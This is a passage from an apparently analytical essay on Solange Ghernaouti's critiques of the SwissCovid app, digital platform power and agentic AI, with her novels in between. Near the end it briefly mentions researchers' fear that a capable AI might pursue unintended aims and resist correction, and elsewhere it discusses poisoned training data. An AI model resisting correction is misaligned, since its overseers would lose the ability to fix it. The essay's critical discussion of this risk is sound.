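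The authorities called the app a success. Swissinfo's *SwissCovid the most downloaded app in Switzerland last year* reports 3.18 million downloads and a government figure of "up to around two million" active users. That is close to the critics' estimate of a peak of about 22% of the population, or roughly 1.9 million people. But downloads show how popular the app was, not whether it worked. The better evidence on the official side is *Early Evidence of Effectiveness of Digital Contact Tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland* (Salathé, Althaus and colleagues, 2020), a study by twenty researchers, including Troncoso. They posted it in September 2020, so it covers at most the first three months, before the large autumn wave.

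The article's most original objection was legal. The government had declared SwissCovid a medical device because it gave health advice such as "call your doctor". Cellier and Ghernaouti thought it barely met the definition, because it diagnosed nothing and protected other people more than its user. They also noticed that someone who quarantined solely because of an alert could not claim compensation for lost earnings, which suggests that the state itself did not treat the alert as medical. But a manufacturer that calls its product a medical device has to follow the rules for one, and they found no public evidence that anyone had tested the app's safety or performance before its first release. The NCSC said in June 2020 that the matter was under discussion, but six months later Cellier and Ghernaouti had still seen no answer.

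The authorities deactivated SwissCovid in April 2022, according to its developer, Ubique. By then Ghernaouti had broadened her criticism. In *Au-delà de la cybersécurité des défis civilisationnels*, an opinion piece for the French organisation CyberCercle, Ghernaouti (2021) wrote that the digital industry had come out of the pandemic stronger, and that some leaders and consumers were still drawn to technological solutionism, the belief that more technology will solve social problems.

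### Fables and novels

In 2020, Ghernaouti published a collection of fables about the digital age. Her first novel, *Off*, written with Philippe Monnin, came out with Slatkine in 2023. It is about the fragility of the digital world, according to the archive entry for an interview about the book on 16 February that year. Much of her non-fiction has the same theme, but a novel can reach readers who have no interest in risk management.

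Publicity for the book *Off* may explain why four of her thirteen appearances in the archive fall between 17 January and 9 March 2023. However, only one of those four entries mentions the book, and the others have general titles such as "Does cybersecurity concern me?".

*Off* won the Prix Littéraire Environnement in 2025. An environmental prize makes sense for a book about computers because Ghernaouti has long complained about the ecological harm of digital technology. Early in 2026 she announced that she and Monnin had written another novel, about intelligence, which Slatkine would publish in March. She did not give its title, and its publication remains unconfirmed.

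## Her public arguments on artificial intelligence and digital power

Since 2023, Ghernaouti has made much the same argument about artificial intelligence in her talks and articles. She argues that a few companies now run networks that were once decentralised, and that their customers, including states, have lost control of their data and are losing control of their decisions. In her view, AI makes these customers more dependent on the companies. She thinks security products cannot fix this because the companies' whole business depends on exploiting data.

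She set out the argument most fully in two talks for a monthly online series. ARCSI, a French association of information-security reservists, keeps records of the series on its website. Master's students wrote up both talks. Veron (2023), *Cybersécurité et intelligence artificielle*, covers the October 2023 talk, and Al Mohaize (2026), *Penser la cybersécurité à l’heure de l’IA agentique*, covers the February 2026 talk. The students mostly paraphrase, so a striking phrase may be the student's rather than Ghernaouti's. Readers can check the 2023 account against her slides, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, which contain Veron's main terms and some harsher ones that Veron left out, such as "digital slavery" and "technofeudalism".

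### From an open network to a few platforms

By Veron's account, Ghernaouti began by saying that computing used to be spread over many machines with many owners, but that a handful of platforms, often foreign ones, now distribute, transmit, process and store most of the data. A firm that once kept files on its own server puts them in a provider's cloud and pays what she called rent for access to its own data, at a price the provider sets. It may also lose legal control of the data, because the provider's home country can apply its laws abroad.

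The history is broadly right, though only the Internet's services have become concentrated. Its basic machinery is still distributed, and anyone with some patience can run a mail server. The worry is not a fringe one, and the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, devotes part of a report on AI to the risk that the largest cloud companies will close the market to competitors.

Ghernaouti calls the result digital colonialism, in which dominant providers extract data from users who depend on them and shape how those users behave. She stretches the term considerably. In 2023 she applied it both to countries that rely on foreign suppliers and to individuals whom software steers from a distance. In 2026 she told a questioner that the belief that AI is indispensable had colonised our minds. The comparison works best where people cannot refuse, as in her example of having to own a phone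 to buy a bus ticket. It works less well for a customer who could change provider with some effort, and "technofeudalism" would suit the complaint about rent better.

AI deepens the dependence because it needs data and computing power, and the platforms already led in both. People who adopt it also hand over decisions. UNIL quoted her on this in its notice of her honorary lecture of 3 December 2024, "Crimes et châtiments à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle" ("crimes and punishments in the age of artificial intelligence"). She said that by giving up control of data and decisions we let foreign companies "condition our present and define our future". She added that AI has "a power of prescription and coercion". The notice came out on 15 November, so the quotes predate the lecture and don't record what she said there.

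*Gouvernance algorithmique et démocratie, des finalités divergentes ?* (Ghernaouti, 2024) applies the argument to democracy. Algorithms help decide who can get a job, a loan or medical care, but voters never chose the rules they follow, and outsiders can rarely check those rules. The companies that write the rules form a "digital oligarchy". Ghernaouti is right that such rules involve political choices. A hospital program that puts the sickest patients first will treat different people from one that favors those likely to benefit most, and no engineer can settle which is fairer.

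But she also writes that nobody ever decides these algorithms openly or democratically, and a book she cites, David G. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022), contains a counterexample. She takes from it a warning against turning moral questions into technical ones. The book describes how the United States spent about ten years rewriting its rules for allocating donated kidneys, while patients and surgeons argued in public over the algorithm.

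### Why security products are not enough

After the pandemic, Ghernaouti had criticised technological solutionism, the faith in more technology. The same faith appears in cybersecurity, where companies hoped AI would make up for their shortage of skilled security staff. In the 2026 talk she replied that they also lack people who can supervise the AI, so the shortage remains. By Al Mohaize's account, she said that the profession did cybersecurity badly before AI and still does. Suppliers sell AI without adequate security built in, so someone has to buy the security separately, and she asked who would pay for it.

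Her deeper objection is that the digital economy exists to exploit data, so protection will always come second. Whether she is right depends on who the data needs protection from. A platform that makes money from its users' data has good reason to protect it from thieves and rivals, and ordinary security products help with that. Only law or a different business model can stop the platform from exploiting the data itself.

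By 2026 she had little faith in law either. She told the audience that it gives way to market pressure and the demand for innovation, and cited the planned reform of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. According to Al Mohaize, she thought the battle for data protection was already lost. That is hard to reconcile with her call elsewhere in the talk for people to take back control.

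### Agents that nobody can audit

The talk of 16 February 2026 was about agentic AI. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Inria, the French national institute for digital research, describes such systems as able to perceive their environment, plan actions, carry them out and reflect on the results. Ghernaouti called agentic AI "more AI in the AI", a set of black boxes that interact with one another and draw on outside resources.

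If a company's AI purchasing agent accepts a quote from a supplier's agent that is ten times too high, the first agent may have misread the quote, the second may have invented it, or another program may have given one of them a wrong exchange rate. The company can inspect only its own part of the chain. Inria (2026) also finds that chaining agents creates problems of accountability, traceability and control beyond those of each agent alone.

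Companies can still audit their own agents in part. By logging every message and payment, a company can reconstruct what its agents did, but not why a model chose one action over another. The log will also miss "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without permission, which Ghernaouti raised as a further obstacle. Microsoft, which sells products to control such tools, reports that 69% of cybersecurity managers see them in use.

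Listeners asked her how to organise responsibility and traceability, and how to stop one agent's failure from spreading to others. She answered that nobody knows how to do this today. She also could not say which arrangements of agents are the most dangerous.

She was clearer about blame, which she placed less on the techniques than on managers' decisions about how much autonomy to give agents and how far to build them into the business. But Al Mohaize also reports her as saying that executives merely carry out AI's orders. These claims conflict, and the first is more useful. A manager who lets an agent prepare payments but not send them, for example, is not merely carrying out its orders.

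Ghernaouti thinks the usual defences of partitioning, monitoring and control no longer suit the problem. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), recognises some of the same difficulties but expects existing institutions to cope, and wants companies to bring AI into their ordinary management of cyber risk. It had run an exercise with two scenarios in which attackers compromised the supply chain of an AI system. The discussions showed that patching AI is complicated, and ANSSI concluded that companies need alternatives to patching and a clearer division of responsibility between suppliers and customers.

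She also described a conflict between speed, intelligence and security. A fast and intelligent system is not secure, an intelligent and secure one is slow, and a fast and secure one can do less. For example, if an agent immediately pays every invoice it judges correct, nothing catches its mistakes. If a person approves each payment, the invoices pile up. If the agent may pay only fixed sums to known suppliers, it is quick and fairly safe but hardly needs AI.

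This is a good rule of thumb, but some limits cause almost no delay or inconvenience. A program can check a spending cap in a fraction of a second, and a cap of 500 francs will not block a bill for printer paper.

### Does zero trust apply to training data?

Under zero trust, a company trusts no user, device or program by default and checks each request for access. According to Al Mohaize, Ghernaouti called this incompatible with how companies design AI, because nobody can trust the mass of data that goes into a model, and some of it may be corrupt.

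She is right about the data, but her conclusion doesn't follow. Zero trust controls access, such as whether a program may open a file at a given moment. A company can use it to restrict who may change its training set, but not to tell whether a web page that an authorised program collected is true.

Zero trust can, however, limit the damage from a bad model. If the invoice agent has learned something harmful and tries to open the payroll, the access check will block it. The check won't stop the agent from paying a forged invoice, because the agent is allowed to pay invoices. Ghernaouti's argument would have been stronger if she had called zero trust insufficient.

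Security companies are more enthusiastic about zero trust. A Trend Micro researcher, in TechRadar's *How Zero Trust can help organizations manage mounting agentic AI security risk*, calls it a "readymade approach" to the risks of agents. Microsoft describes an emerging consensus that every agent should have its own identity, as human users do. If 50,000 users had four agents each, that would add 200,000 identities to manage. Both companies have products to sell, and identities and permissions would not stop the forged invoice.

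Ghernaouti objected to treating AI agents as employees at all, arguing that it upsets what companies know about managing risk. Her objection has some merit, because an employee who pays a forged invoice can be questioned and disciplined, and giving an agent a staff account does not make it answerable in the same way.

### Integrity and hallucination

Ghernaouti thinks companies know how to provide two of the three standard security properties. They use authentication and encryption for confidentiality, and redundancy, such as spare machines, for availability. She said nobody knows how to control the third, integrity, in an AI system that may use corrupted data and run on corrupted systems.

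Ghernaouti is right that there is no general guarantee that what a model learned is sound, which is her point about integrity. Her claim is wrong for integrity in the narrow sense, that nobody has secretly altered the data, because a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a model's file since its maker signed it. But a maker can sign a model that learned from poisoned data, and the signature will still be valid.

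For ordinary software, a mathematical proof can establish more than a signature can. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program has a particular security property, such as never reading memory it is not allowed to read. Such a proof is also an exception to her three-way conflict, because engineers complete it before the program runs and it need not slow the program down.

Proofs do not solve her main problem, though. A proof requires a precise statement of the claim being proved, and nobody has a precise version of "this language model has learned nothing harmful". Proofs can protect the software around an agent, but they do not make the model itself easier to vouch for.

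In the same talk, Ghernaouti complained of a war of narratives, notably between American and Chinese models, that turns AI into a matter of belief. *IA et cybersécurité*, a paper by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, also warns that boasting about a model's dangers is a clever way for companies to attract investors. Such claims may still be true, so customers also need independent tests.

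Ghernaouti also said that what people call hallucination, when a model produces false statements, is normal behaviour that follows from its design. This is largely right, because a language model builds its answer from patterns in its training data, and the same process produces true and false sentences. Developers can still make errors rarer, for instance by having the model consult documents and cite them, and a company can treat the remaining errors as a factory treats its defect rate. The point also supports her 2023 argument that suppliers should answer for the quality and reliability of their AI instead of leaving the risk to users, since suppliers can't easily blame bad luck for errors that follow from their product's design.

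### A regulator that would not work yet

A member of the 2026 audience asked whether AI needs a regulatory authority. Ghernaouti said it does, but that one would not work for now because the suppliers appoint themselves as regulators. She was also sceptical about the EU's Digital Services Act in 2023, saying that users would go on giving the technology giants their data, even their health data.

On 2 August, six months after the 2026 talk, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppliers are therefore no longer regulated only by themselves in the EU, though Switzerland is not a member.

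The powers will work only if the Commission is willing to use them against very large companies. The market pressure that Ghernaouti blames for weakening data protection could also make the Commission less willing to do so.

Her remarks on the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 were less careful. She took a summit question about how to regulate the development and use of AI as a sign that powerful states and companies wanted as little regulation as possible, but the question does not show that. She also objected to a question about "resilience" to the risks of agentic AI because, she argued, the word implies that security has already failed. Redundancy rests on the same assumption, yet she counts it among the things the profession does well.

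Her stronger objection was that the question was framed to assume further innovation, without considering what AI is for. The Indian government's account of the summit's discussion of agents, NeGD's *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable* (2026), reports that participants discussed productivity gains and treated accountability and public trust as the way to manage a change already under way.

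### Digital restraint and what it would cost

Ghernaouti's alternative is *retenue numérique*, or digital restraint, which means deliberately using less digital technology and keeping it for purposes that justify its downsides, instead of rushing ahead. Veron presents this as a proposal, but the 2023 slide is worded as a question about whether restraint might be "real progress".

In the discussion, Ghernaouti said that society should rank its uses of digital technology and, especially in a crisis, keep it for what is strictly necessary, to save energy and reduce dependence. She thought many applications were mainly entertainment. When one listener worried that going backwards would hold back medicine, she replied that she wanted reasoned and reasonable use, not a retreat, and that cutting resource-hungry entertainment could free resources for essential work.

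She admitted that the process could be painful and would need a plan and political will. She ruled out suppliers, technology giants and politicians who do not understand the problem, but did not say who should rank uses of the Internet by how necessary they are. This is a serious gap, because an authority that could do so would have great power over what people watch and say, which is hard to reconcile with her defence of civil liberties. Smaller steps, such as a bus company continuing to sell paper tickets, require no such ranking.

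Restraint has another drawback, because attackers need not practise it. A month after Ghernaouti's 2026 talk, Guy-Philippe Goldstein of the École de guerre économique, a French business school, spoke in the same series about how defenders could adapt to avoid losing the "race" (ARCSI, 2026). Ghernaouti had promised in her invitation to cover the benefits of agentic AI for security as well as the risks, but Al Mohaize records almost nothing on the benefits. She still needs to address the objection that a company refusing defensive agents might respond more slowly to an automated attack.

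Her most practical proposal is for organisations to develop their own open-source generative models and keep their data on site. She made it in 2023 when asked about a French "sovereign" AI service from the company Docaposte. She thought such a service could be a good idea for particular needs if the organisation had the skills to maintain it and the necessary computers, electricity and suitable data, but she conceded that perhaps only a few could manage this. A small clinic almost certainly could not build a model from scratch, and if it downloaded one, it would inherit the choices of the model's American or Chinese designers, something she objects to.

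Local models would still keep sensitive data away from a distant supplier, and they could weaken what she calls digital monoculture, in which everyone does AI the same way. If thousands of organisations use one model, a single flaw can affect them all. Sociologist Dominique Boullier makes a related point against generalising about AI, noting that some researchers still build smaller systems and insist on explainable ones. Ghernaouti's general statements about AI as a black box tend to leave out such systems.

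In 2026, she advised that a company wanting to use AI in its services ask what it would lose and whether it could do the job another way. This is sensible and takes little effort, provided the company also asks what it would lose by not using AI. For example, an automated receptionist may fail to detect worry in a patient's voice, but it can take bookings at night.

In 2023 a listener asked what scientific work supported her claims. She said such work existed and other researchers shared her views, but funding for it was hard to get, partly because the money often comes from the dominant companies. Veron records no specific study in her answer, though the slides end with three pages of books. The funding difficulty may be real, but it isn't evidence for her claims.

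### Power over people and control over AI

When Ghernaouti talks about losing control, she means losing it to the companies and states that run digital systems. In 2026 she began with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that AI might affect. Many AI safety researchers instead fear that a very capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. Neither student reports her view of that possibility, and she does not discuss it in the 2023 slides or the 2024 article.

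The two concerns can still lead to similar complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how the AI summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's practical effects in New Delhi. Ghernaouti found the questions in New Delhi too friendly to industry, although the new focus should have suited her better. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, covered the summit in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

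Dependence on foreign companies and the danger of the models themselves need different remedies. An open model on a hospital's own computers would reduce the hospital's dependence on a foreign company. Releasing a dangerous model openly would not make it safer, and could make it harder to withdraw, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy.
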